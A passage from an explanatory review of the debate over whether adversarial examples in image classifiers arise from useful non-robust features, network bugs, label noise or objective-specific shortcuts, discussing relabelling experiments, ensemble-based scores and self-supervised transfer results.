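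They ran the test again with a robust network as the victim. A small perturbation rarely changes such a network's answer, so PGD has little non-robust signal to insert. With fixed targets, the newly trained network got 5.8% of clean images right and gave the shifted answer on 65.5%. Perturbing and relabelling images is therefore not enough to produce the 43.7% accuracy. The victim model must also respond to non-robust features.

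The networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected to check whether years of tuning on the original test images had inflated scores. The fixed-target network scored 44% and the random-target network 55%.

The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret and weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 figures, which come from ten equal classes. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in Restricted ImageNet. Unless the researchers balanced the test images, about 58% of them show dogs, and the accuracy mostly measures how well a network recognises dogs. However, the fixed-target network did not get its 64.4% by defaulting to its most common training label, because the shift gives the dog photographs a different label in training.

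Tanay and Griffin had guessed that the perturbations of deep networks come from overfitting. Engstrom and colleagues describe what the relabelling test would find if overfitting were the only cause. A classifier would put a large weight on a feature that happens to fit its training images but doesn't help predict the labels of new ones, and an attacker could push this feature up or down to get any answer. A second network trained on the perturbed images would learn to rely on the same useless feature and would fail on clean images. Since the second network succeeded, at least some of what PGD inserts must predict labels on photographs that neither network had seen. Critics have objected that the second network only copies the victim model, but copying useless features would not have given it good accuracy either.

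These perturbations therefore generalise in the sense that they predict the labels of clean images. The evidence comes from 100-step PGD and does not directly apply to single-step FGSM.

### How much of the signal is robust?

The fixed-target test rules out an explanation that the random-target test leaves open. In his other comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that some of the 63.3% came from robust features, because a perturbation can shift a robust feature slightly even if it cannot reverse it.

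Engstrom and colleagues explain the mechanism with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can move it by at most 0.1. The labels are coded the same way, with "cat" as +1 and "dog" as −1. When the labels are random, the feature's average correlation with them starts at zero, and the attack raises it to 0.1 by moving the feature 0.1 towards each assigned label. A network that learns this weak correlation will classify real cats and dogs perfectly, because the feature appears at full strength in real photographs. If instead every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the attack lowers a cat's feature only from 1 to 0.9, and the correlation with the new labels is −0.9. A network that uses the feature will then get every real photograph wrong.

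Goh looked for such leakage using features he could prove were robust. He trained a robust linear model on CIFAR-10 and used its ten outputs, one per class, as his features. He then trained two linear classifiers on these features alone, one with the random-target set and one with the fixed-target set, and tested both on clean CIFAR-10 images. The random-target classifier had 23.5% accuracy and the fixed-target classifier had 6.81%, which is below chance.

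He reports the first result as 23.5% "out of 88%", but the 88% appears to be a slip. His features and test images come from CIFAR-10, where the random-target network scored 63.3%. The only random-target result that rounds to 88% is the 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet. His second total, 44%, does match CIFAR-10. The 23.5% is 37% of the corrected total, compared with 27% of the total he gives. However, random guessing would score 10%, and subtracting that from both figures leaves the robust features with 13.5 points out of 53.3, or about a quarter. This is still a rough comparison, because the network may have classified the same images correctly by using other features.

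Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound because non-linear robust features might reveal more leakage. The test with a robust victim model also suggests that leakage occurs. With random targets, the new network scored 25.2% on clean images, although the perturbations should have contained little non-robust signal.

The attack might have reversed some of his features, weakening the result, because he checked that they were robust within an L2 distance of 0.25 but allowed perturbations of up to 0.5. If it had reversed most of them, however, the fixed-target classifier would have scored above chance.

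Engstrom and colleagues accept the concern and say it was one of their main reasons for creating the fixed-target set. Goh agrees that this set provides stronger evidence, and he finds it plausible that non-robust features account for most of its accuracy. Any feature that survives the attack, not only the linear ones Goh chose, still points to the original class, so in the fixed-target set it can only lower accuracy on clean images. The 43.7% is therefore the better estimate of the accuracy that non-robust features can produce by themselves, and it is probably too low, because the visible content of the new network's training images was also misleading.

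### Repetitions in 2026

Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions on CIFAR-10, again with a ResNet-50. Their networks scored 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. The first score is almost the same as in 2019, while the second is ten points lower than it was then but still more than three times chance.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, found similar results on small medical images. They ran the random-target test on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of medical scans and microscope images, using a 16-layer convolutional network, images of 32 by 32 pixels and 100-step PGD with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the new network reached 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.55% for training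 on the original images. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with two classes, it reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. All five results were well above chance, even when they doubled the limit to 8/255. They did not use fixed targets, so some of this accuracy may come from robust features.

They also tested the networks on blurred, noisy, compressed and otherwise degraded versions of the test images. The networks trained on relabelled images did only slightly better than chance on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. Networks with ordinary training also lost much of their accuracy, falling to 24.89% on PathMNIST, while adversarially trained networks kept 45.78%. The signal in the perturbations predicts labels on new images of the same kind, but it loses most of its predictive value when the image quality changes, even without an attack.

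All of these experiments use convolutional networks and low-resolution images. Mouton and colleagues expect similar results from vision transformers, the other main family of image models, but have not tested them. Nobody seems to have published a replication on large models or text in 2025 or 2026. Researchers working on text would also need a substitute for ε, because words are discrete and can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 4/255.

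### Contrived non-robust features

Goh also objects to the definition. He first looked for useful, non-robust features among simple linear ones, in the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He broke the images down into their singular vectors, a set of basic patterns that together can reproduce any image in the data. The finely detailed patterns were less robust than the coarse ones, but also less useful. No single pattern was both useful and non-robust, so he combined patterns in two different ways to build features that were.

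One way to construct a predictive but fragile feature is to add up many fragile patterns, each with the sign that agrees with the label. Each pattern predicts the class only weakly, but if the patterns are uncorrelated enough, their sum predicts it well. An attacker can then shift all of them at once. Goh considers this the closest match to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. It also brings the feature account close to the linear one, since in both the attacker relies on many small contributions adding up, but here the signs of the weights come from the data.

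A feature can also count as useful and non-robust if it mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose that r is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs and hardly moves under attack, while u is unrelated to the label and an attacker can shift it by 5. The mixture 0.8r + 0.6u has variance one and a correlation of 0.8 with the label, so it is useful. By moving only u, the attacker reduces the correlation to 0.8 − 3 = −2.2, which makes the mixture non-robust even though u carries no information about cats or dogs. This case fits the definition, but it should not count as support for the theory that perturbations manipulate useful features.

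Ilyas and colleagues concede in the paper that their definition allows such mixtures. In their reply to Goh, they argue that the fixed-target experiment rules them out in practice. With a mixture, PGD would flip u and leave r in place, so an image labelled "deer" would still have the cat's value of r. The new network would learn to connect the cat's r with "deer" and fail on clean images. Goh agrees that the experiment separates the two kinds of feature, and finds this surprising. The argument counts against the idea that all non-robust features are mixtures, but a trained network may still have some, because it could use both kinds and still score 43.7%. Both sides regard a definition that separates the two as an open problem.

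### Two normal distributions

Ilyas and colleagues also study a problem simple enough for exact proofs. Each data point x has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The point is drawn from a normal distribution with mean y·μ and covariance Σ, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. With enough data, it finds the true values. It then classifies x by the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. If the coordinates vary independently, each one's weight is its entry in μ divided by its variance.

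In a two-coordinate example, the first coordinate has class averages of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1. The second has averages of only ±0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so it separates the classes better. Each weight is the positive class average divided by the variance, which gives 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40, and the classifier is right 98.7% of the time. An average positive point has an output of 1 + 4 = 5. An attacker who lowers the second coordinate by 0.2 reduces the output by 8, to −3, which changes the predicted class. The same change to the first coordinate would lower the output by only 0.2.

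The classifier measures distance in standard deviations, so a step of 0.2 along the second coordinate counts as four, while the attacker's L2 limit treats a step of 0.2 the same in every direction. The first theorem makes this difference precise for an attacker who is penalised for the size of the perturbation instead of facing a fixed limit. For a given total variance, the attacker does the least harm when the data vary equally in all directions, because the two measures of distance then agree apart from scale. Harm here means the rise in the model's loss, which reflects how improbable the perturbed points are under the fitted distribution. The formula does not contain μ, so it does not directly give the number of points that change class.

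The second theorem describes adversarial training. The learner still finds the true averages, but for small perturbation limits it overestimates the variances, as if it had blended Σ with a matrix that treats all directions alike. The learned covariance is

½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the matrix that treats all directions alike and λ becomes smaller as the attacker becomes stronger. Setting λ = 4 in the two-coordinate example raises the second variance from 0.0025 to about 0.28, and the weights become about 0.69 and 0.36. The attack with a step of 0.2 no longer flips an average point in any direction. Clean accuracy falls to about 85%, because the classifier has given up most of its best evidence.

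The third theorem shows that, in the worst case over possible class averages, adversarial training brings the classifier's gradient closer to the line joining the two averages. In the example, the angle between the gradient and this line shrinks from 83 degrees to 22. The ordinary classifier's boundary is therefore tilted in Tanay and Griffin's sense, and the tilt improves accuracy because the low-variance direction here separates the classes.

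This model shows how useful features can make a classifier fragile, but it cannot show that they cause the fragility of real networks. When the coordinates vary independently, the classifier gives weight only to coordinates where the class averages differ. By construction, then, every weakness in the model comes from a useful feature.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that correcting errors such as overfitting will not make a classifier robust while ordinary training still allows it to use non-robust features. Despite the title of their paper, they do not claim that these features explain every adversarial example in real networks. Engstrom and colleagues list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they did not intend to make, and they accept that overfitting and high dimension can produce adversarial examples. They also do not claim that the dataset is the only cause, since some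 architectures may be unable to learn a given non-robust feature.

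## The error account: perturbations that teach a new model nothing

Adversarial examples can also come from faults in a single trained network. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that almost always fool one CIFAR-10 network but almost never fool others of the same design. When he used them in the relabelling test, the new network learned nothing that helped it classify clean photographs. He calls such examples bugs, meaning errors that reflect no property of the data. He accepts that the test works for ordinary attacks, writing that "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well".

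### Fooling one network and no others

PGD follows the victim model's gradient. Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify a photograph of a dog as an aeroplane. Photographs of aeroplanes usually contain a lot of blue sky, so blueness is real evidence for "aeroplane", and the gradient will probably make the dog bluer. The gradient will also contain directions that work only because of quirks in this network's weights. PGD follows both kinds of direction at once, so its success does not show whether the quirks would have been enough by themselves.

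To find out, Nakkiran trained ten more networks with the victim's architecture, an 18-layer ResNet, each from different random starting weights. His attack takes the same kind of steps as targeted PGD but minimises a different loss:

L(f, x, t) + (1/10) Σ L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here f is the victim model, f₁ to f₁₀ are the other networks, x is the image as altered so far, t is the target class and y is the true class. For a picture of a dog with the target "aeroplane", L(f, x, t) falls as the victim's confidence in "aeroplane" rises. The average loss over the other ten networks falls as their confidence in "dog" rises. If bluer pixels push all eleven networks towards "aeroplane", they lower the first term and raise the second, so the attack gains little from them. It gains most from changes that affect only the victim.

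Nakkiran also considered removing the shared part more literally, by subtracting the ten networks' average gradient towards t from the victim's own. This worked well for small ε, but his main version was easier to optimise for larger ε.

He ran each attack for ten steps, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 or an L2 limit of 2.5. He then tested the images on a freshly trained network from outside the ensemble, and repeated the relabelling test with a fixed target for each class, so that cat images, for example, were labelled "deer".

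| Attack and limit | Victim gives the target class | New network gives the target class | Relabelling test: clean accuracy | Relabelling test: accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

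The attack did not use the network from outside the ensemble, so ten networks were enough to represent other ResNet-18s in general. In the relabelling test, the new network scored 75.9% on shifted labels and only 2.5% on clean images because it mostly learned to match the visible content of the pictures with the wrong labels.

The results for ordinary PGD are also weaker than those of Ilyas and colleagues, whose network scored 43.7% on clean images and only 16.2% on shifted labels. Engstrom and colleagues cited those two scores in their reply to Nakkiran, arguing that if PGD leaked only a little non-robust signal, the new network would mostly follow the visible content. The network in Nakkiran's L-infinity experiment with ordinary PGD did so. The amount of signal therefore depends a good deal on the set-up, although 23.7% is still more than twice the rate for guessing on a test where following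 the visible content gives the wrong answer.

Nakkiran's loss makes his relabelling result harder to interpret. It keeps ten networks confident that a cat is a cat, which may add faint cat signal to the image. Because these images are labelled "deer", the added signal would also teach the new network to call cats "deer". The new network's low clean accuracy could therefore come partly from added cat signal, and not only from missing deer signal.

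Crawford and colleagues also ran the test with random targets, which removes this problem because extra cat signal then appears equally often with all ten labels. Clean accuracy fell from 62.0% with ordinary PGD to 11.3% with Nakkiran's method, hardly better than guessing. With fixed targets, it fell from 33.4% to 7.8%. The 11.3% result is the best evidence that perturbations made with Nakkiran's method contain almost nothing a new network can use.

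Nakkiran also points out a security risk implied by the feature account's results. If an attacker adds a faint deer signal to cat photographs but leaves the label as "cat", a new network should learn to call real deer "cats". An attacker who could imperceptibly alter every training image could therefore make a classifier systematically wrong, even with correct training labels. Nakkiran infers from the original experiment that this would work on 43.7% of test images, though he did not run the attack.

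### Black and white squares

Photographs contain useful patterns of many kinds, so experiments on CIFAR-10 cannot show whether a network can become fragile when there are no fragile patterns to learn. Nakkiran therefore invented a task that he believes has none. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise that changes each pixel by at most 0.1. He also gave 10% of the images the wrong label.

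A white pixel is always at least 0.9 and a black one at most −0.9, so a linear classifier that adds up the pixels identifies the colour correctly even if an attacker moves every pixel by almost 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01, a tenth of the largest random noise already in the pixels, was enough to change its prediction on almost every test image.

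The network became vulnerable only when the training data had both wrong labels and pixel noise. If the labels are all correct, training doesn't push the network to treat two white squares differently, and without pixel noise it can't, because all white squares are identical. With both, it can fit the wrong labels only by memorising the noise patterns of about a thousand mislabelled squares, so its output has to change sharply between images that are nearly the same. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, before it had memorised these patterns. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier behaved similarly when they forced it to fit a few images of pure noise, so this kind of failure is not specific to deep networks.

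Nakkiran avoids the formal definition of a non-robust feature here because he considers it vacuous. He argues that, for any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust function that takes the same values on all real images and differs only on images that never occur. By that definition, even the squares have non-robust features. He wants a definition that depends only on the geometry of the data but says he knows of no satisfactory one. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the non-robust features of trained networks rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. If so, a perturbation that looks meaningless to a person may still be related to something visible.

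Engstrom and colleagues point out that networks trained on the squares stay robust when there is no label noise or overfitting, which fits their view that the dataset matters.

### Memorised labels and nearby mistakes

The squares illustrate a more general result. Suppose a mislabelled training image lies within ε of a test image. A model that fits every training label gives the wrong answer for that training image, so an attacker can fool the model by changing the test image into the training image. The perturbation then carries no useful information about the wrong class, because the training image has that label by mistake.

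Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that a small rate of label noise can make a large part of the data vulnerable in this way. They divide the data into groups of images so close together that a permitted perturbation can turn any image in a group into any other. One mislabelled training image then makes its whole group vulnerable.

For example, suppose a group contains 1% of all images and 1% of labels are wrong. A training set of 50,000 images will include five mislabelled images from that group on average, and the chance that it includes none is below 1%. The proof assumes that a limited number of such groups covers much of the data and that each group belongs to a single class.

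Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed both assumptions. Take any bounded region that contains a share P of the data, and let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover it. If a share η of the labels is wrong, and the training set has at least

(8N / Pη) · log(2N / δ)

images, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model that fits all the training labels is vulnerable on at least P/4 of the data. This holds for any architecture and any training method.

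But N grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For MNIST, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would need about 10^784 images, while experiments show a strong effect with 50,000. They also prove that a better general bound is impossible, because for some data a robust model can fit an exponentially large set of noisy examples. Explaining real networks would require knowing how they fit wrong labels. A model could put a tiny exception around each mislabelled image and be right everywhere else. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that neural networks make larger exceptions than they need to.

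Some of Sanyal and colleagues' experiments support this mechanism. They took one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1 from MNIST, made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to them, and flipped some of the labels. When the noise was weak, the network could not fit the wrong labels and stayed robust. When the noise was strong, the network fitted them all, and its robustness fell sharply while its error on clean images stayed close to zero. In the network's internal representation, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images, as the theory predicts. Adversarial examples were far rarer early in training, before the network had memorised the wrong labels.

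Sanyal and colleagues also found images that were already mislabelled in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks with ordinary training fitted these wrong labels, but adversarially trained networks did not. The researchers also gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. An ordinary network fitted every training label, while an adversarially trained one got 997 wrong, 994 of them on images with random labels. However, 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images is 9,000, so even the adversarially trained network must have fitted most of the random labels.

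Label noise probably explains little of the fragility of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had got about 9% of the labels wrong. These networks were almost as robust as ones trained on the original labels, while the same rate of random errors reduced robustness more. Human errors tend to fall on unusual images, which have few close neighbours that a wrong label could affect. Sanyal and colleagues say that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust, and that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them.

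### Transfer and learnability

Ilyas and colleagues treat Nakkiran's result as support for their theory. His perturbations don't transfer to other models, and a new model learns nothing from them, which fits their earlier argument that the two properties go together. They attribute transfer to non-robust features that models share, so they expect a network that is easy to fool with another model's perturbations to also learn more from them.

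Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures, using perturbations made with a single ResNet-50. For each architecture, they measured how often the perturbations fooled a normally trained network. They also trained a new network of that architecture on the fixed-target relabelled set and measured its accuracy on clean images. The architectures that reached higher accuracy after this training were also easier to fool. Nakkiran suggested repeating the comparison with targeted attacks, which succeed only if the attacked network predicts the chosen class, and the pattern was the same.

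Engstrom and colleagues then added a point for Nakkiran's perturbations, which produced almost no transfer and almost no learning, and the point fell on the existing trend line. This supports their theory, because Nakkiran had not designed his attack with the plot in mind. But it is only one point added to five, and it varies the perturbations, whereas the original five vary the architecture and keep the perturbations the same.

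The trend across architectures has another possible explanation. A network that processes images much as a ResNet-50 does may be both easier to fool with a ResNet-50's perturbations and better at learning from them. The same trend would then appear even if some of the transfer came from a design weakness unrelated to the classes. That weakness could not explain the new networks' clean accuracy, but it could inflate the transfer rates.

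Theoretical work suggests that transfer could also arise in other ways. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that, under its model of how images arise, two accurate classifiers must share adversarial perturbations, whatever features they use. However, *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a task on which adversarial examples do not transfer between linear and quadratic models, even though both are vulnerable.

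Both sides accept that features and bugs can each produce adversarial examples. Nakkiran's experiment does not show how often an ordinary attack relies on each, because he built his attack to find bugs.

### Sorting adversarial examples with an ensemble

Nakkiran used an ensemble to design perturbations that other networks ignore. In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. They attack a network with ordinary targeted PGD, then use an ensemble to check whether other networks would have ignored the resulting perturbation.

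For each victim model they train four more networks with the same architecture, data and training procedure, but different random starting weights. They average the four networks' class probabilities for the original image and again for the perturbed one. They then compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages, a standard measure of the difference between sets of probabilities that is zero when the sets are identical. Finally, they divide it by the typical distance between two clean images from the original and target classes:

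score = distance(original image, perturbed image) / average distance between clean images of the two classes

When PGD makes the victim network classify a picture of a cat as a dog, a score of 1 means that the four other networks' outputs differ as much between the two versions of the picture as between a real cat and a real dog. A score close to 0 means that their outputs barely change, and Crawford and colleagues call such an example an adversarial bug. This interpretation depends on their explicit assumption that a large change in the ensemble's output means the attack has altered real features of the data. They base the assumption on earlier findings that networks with different starting weights end up with very similar decision boundaries. They expect it to fail for some architectures and datasets, particularly where performance varies a lot between training runs.

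As a check, they used the random changes they had applied to images during training, such as flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts. This training encourages a network to rely on patterns that survive such changes, so a perturbation that exploits those patterns should survive them too. They built adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 16/255 and applied the changes. The victim model still assigned the target class to 95.1% of the ordinary PGD examples, but to only 3.9% of those built by Nakkiran's method. It classified 85.7% of the Nakkiran examples correctly.

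The gap is very large, but part of it may again come from the design of Nakkiran's attack. If the attack adds signal for the true class, the victim model is more likely to return to that class once the rest of the perturbation stops working. The test also compares perturbations at the two extremes of transferability, so it provides less evidence about the many examples with scores in between.

### What changes with ε and with training

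Crawford and colleagues then scored the results of 100-step targeted PGD on ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, counting only attacks that changed the network's answer. The table also includes networks trained adversarially and others trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which keeps the loss low even under the most harmful small change to the network's weights.

| Training | ε | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks with a score below 0.01 | Successful attacks with a score below 0.10 |
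|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| SAM | 1/255 | 79.1% | 0.5% | 27.8% |
| SAM | 3/255 | 7.5% | 0.5% | 16.2% |
| SAM | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| SAM | 8/255 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 36.6% |
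| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

With ordinary training, the smallest perturbations are often bugs, but almost none at 8/255 are. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting bugs takes smaller perturbations than changing shared features, and that PGD tends to use shared features once ε is large enough to change them. They found a similar decline on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, where the share of scores below 0.10 fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

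The share of bugs depends on the cut-off. At ε = 1/255, it is 23.1% with a cut-off of 0.01 and 64.3% with a cut-off of 0.10, and the data give no reason to prefer either cut-off. The share also counts only successful attacks. At 1/255, the attack succeeds on at most a third of the test images, so examples with scores below 0.10 make up no more than about 22% of the whole test set. At 3/255, the attack almost always succeeds, and that figure can be as high as 38%. So as ε rises from 1/255 to 3/255, the share of bugs among successful attacks falls, but their number may well rise.

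The 0.2% at 8/255 understates how many images have a usable bug at that size. Nakkiran's attack used the same limit and succeeded 98.6% of the time with almost no transfer, so a suitable bug was available for nearly every image. PGD keeps lowering the loss for all 100 steps, even after the victim changes its answer. With a generous limit, it can exploit a bug and alter shared features in the same image. The score then counts that image as relying on features, even if the bug alone would have fooled the victim.

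Crawford and colleagues report that adversarial training protects networks against bugs at small ε as well as making their features more robust. The high accuracy at 5/255 in the table supports this, because few attacks of any kind succeed. Yet at 8/255, 36.6% of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network have scores below 0.10, compared with 0.2% for the ordinary one. Much of that difference is probably because a perturbation of 8/255 is large enough to alter the ordinary network's shared features but often too small to alter the robust network's. Comparing the two networks' resistance to bugs directly would require running Nakkiran's attack on both.

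In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) found that SAM makes networks more robust than ordinary training, without reducing clean accuracy. One proposed explanation was that SAM, like adversarial training, teaches networks more robust features. In the table, SAM raises accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, and the share of successful attacks with scores below 0.10 drops from 64.3% to 27.8%.

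Crawford and colleagues tested whether the features had also become more robust by using the ensemble's gradients to search for the smallest perturbation that would fool the victim. It averaged 0.013 of the pixel range (about three levels) for both ordinary and SAM-trained networks, and 0.051 (about 13 levels) for adversarially trained ones. SAM therefore seems to remove bugs while leaving the features as fragile as before, which would explain why it helps only against small perturbations and doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

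Crawford and colleagues also plotted the loss around a few individual images. They found that bugs sit in narrow dips, where a slight random change quickly raises the loss for the target class. The loss around other adversarial examples is about as flat as it is around clean images. This fits the augmentation test, in which small changes to the image undid most of Nakkiran's perturbations.

### Whether a shared weakness is a real feature

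The metric presupposes that what the networks share is real. Crawford and colleagues support this mainly with the relabelling test, where perturbations that do not transfer also fail to teach a new network. This shows that unshared perturbations carry little signal, but not that every shared perturbation carries some. A new network does learn from a set of 50,000 ordinary PGD examples, but some of them could transfer without contributing anything to what it learns.

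The five networks in each experiment share an architecture as well as the patterns in the data. *Adversarial Example Decomposition* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2018) found that one component of a perturbation depends on the architecture and transfers better to retrained networks of the same design. A survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), describes a large study in which targeted adversarial examples did not transfer between architectures at all, and transfer could reveal which architecture a model used. With an ensemble of identical architectures, such perturbations would be counted as changes to real features.

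The networks also learn from the same training images, including the mislabelled ones. If all five memorise the same wrong label, a perturbation that moves a test image towards that training image could fool all of them. The score would then count a dataset error as a feature, although it is the kind of fault that Nakkiran's squares illustrate. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but the results with human labels suggest that it is not common on CIFAR-10.

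A similar doubt applies to SAM, because Crawford and colleagues compare each SAM network with other SAM networks. If SAM makes networks more alike, perturbations will transfer more often and scores will rise, even if the perturbations contain no more signal than before. The higher accuracy at 1/255, which does not depend on the ensemble, shows that SAM gives some protection, but the claim that it specifically removes bugs relies on the ensemble comparison.

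Some shared perturbations do carry real signal. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* studies perturbations that shift images along the difference between the two classes' averages. That direction depends on the data, not on any model's weights. Networks with other architectures also learned from a ResNet-50's perturbations to classify clean photographs, so those perturbations cannot merely exploit a weakness peculiar to ResNet-50s.

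A low score is therefore better evidence than a high one. A low score indicates that a perturbation exploits something peculiar to one network, while a high score may reflect a useful feature, a weakness of the architecture or a mistake in the training labels. To separate useful features from weaknesses of the architecture, one could build perturbations that fool many ResNet-50s but no other kind of network, and run the relabelling test on them. If a new ResNet-50 trained on the relabelled images did no better than chance on clean photographs, the perturbations would be exploiting a weakness that ResNet-50s share rather than a feature of the data.

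## The shortcut account: signal useful to only one kind of training

So far, nearly every network in these experiments has learned from labels. Li and colleagues think this makes the relabelling test too easy. They argue that non-robust features are shortcuts that help a network predict labels but are of little use to one trained with a different objective. In their view, a feature is truly useful only if networks trained with several different objectives can learn from it.

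### Usefulness across training objectives

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels, on a task whose answer is already in the images. Li and colleagues tested three kinds. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images. Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that has been added to images.

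None of these networks outputs class labels, so researchers test them with a linear probe. They freeze the network, take the list of numbers it produces for each image, and train a linear classifier to predict the label from that list. High accuracy means the list contains information about the class in a form that is easy to use.

For a feature g and a training objective T, Li and colleagues define usefulness U(g, T) as the probe's accuracy when the network has learned from images containing only g. Some objectives give lower accuracy than others even on ordinary photographs, so they divide by U(T), the probe's accuracy after training on the original images:

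relative usefulness(g, T) = U(g, T) / U(T)

worst-case score(g) = the lowest relative usefulness of g over all the objectives

If contrastive learning gives 80% accuracy from the original photographs and 40% from a feature alone, the feature's relative usefulness is 0.5. Taking the lowest score across objectives means a feature has to work for all of them.

They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they started with randomly chosen images and altered each one until a network's representation of it resembled that of a target image. They used an adversarially trained network for the robust versions and an ordinary one for the non-robust versions.

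| Dataset | Features | Masked modelling | Contrastive | Diffusion | Training with labels | Published worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 | 0.672 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 | 0.134 |

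The non-robust set for CIFAR-10 was slightly more useful than the robust one for training with labels, but much less useful for training without them. The published worst cases for Tiny-ImageNet do not match the definition, which is the lowest entry in each row. Those entries are 0.691 and 0.074, and using them would widen the gap.

The low scores are still above chance. A contrastive network in the same paper classified 78.51% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. If that is the right baseline, a relative usefulness of 0.433 means about 34% accuracy, compared with 10% from guessing. On Tiny-ImageNet, guessing gives 0.5%, so a relative usefulness of 0.074 is also above chance unless the baseline accuracy is below about 7%.

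### Transfer between objectives

If non-robust features are specific to one training objective, perturbations should transfer poorly between networks trained on different objectives. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways on CIFAR-10.

In one test they took two ResNet-18s, one trained with labels and one by contrastive learning, and attacked each in two ways, by raising either the cross-entropy loss or the contrastive loss. Raising one loss had only a limited effect on the other. An attack on the contrastive loss, for example, reduced classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while an attack on cross-entropy reduced it to 0.78%.

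But part of this gap comes from the details of the attack. The contrastive loss normally includes random changes to the image and an extra network layer, and with both removed, the attack lowered accuracy to 59.76%. When Li and colleagues replaced the loss with a simpler one, which only pushes the network's representation of the altered image away from that of the original, accuracy fell to 33.20%. They accept that the distinction between objectives "is not absolute".

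For the other test, they put a linear classifier on top of each network and attacked the cross-entropy loss every time, so that only the networks differed. Perturbations transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained with different objectives. Most of the comparisons between objectives also changed the architecture, since the masked-modelling network was a vision transformer and the diffusion model was a U-Net. But the contrastive and label-trained networks were both ResNets, and perturbations still transferred poorly between them.

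That pair helps address the doubt, raised about the error account's ensemble metric, that networks of one design may share a weakness unrelated to the classes. If the ResNet design were the main reason for transfer, a contrastive ResNet should be nearly as easy to fool as a label-trained one. It evidently wasn't, so the training objective matters a good deal.

### Unreal, or specific to labels?

Li and colleagues' comparison of non-robust features to backdoors is weaker than it looks, because a backdoor relies on a mark that someone plants in the training images and that ordinary photographs lack. A network that had learned only the mark would do no better than chance on a clean test set. Ilyas and colleagues' fixed-target network did far better than chance, so whatever it learned was in ordinary photographs before any attack, like the speckle from the shelter's camera.

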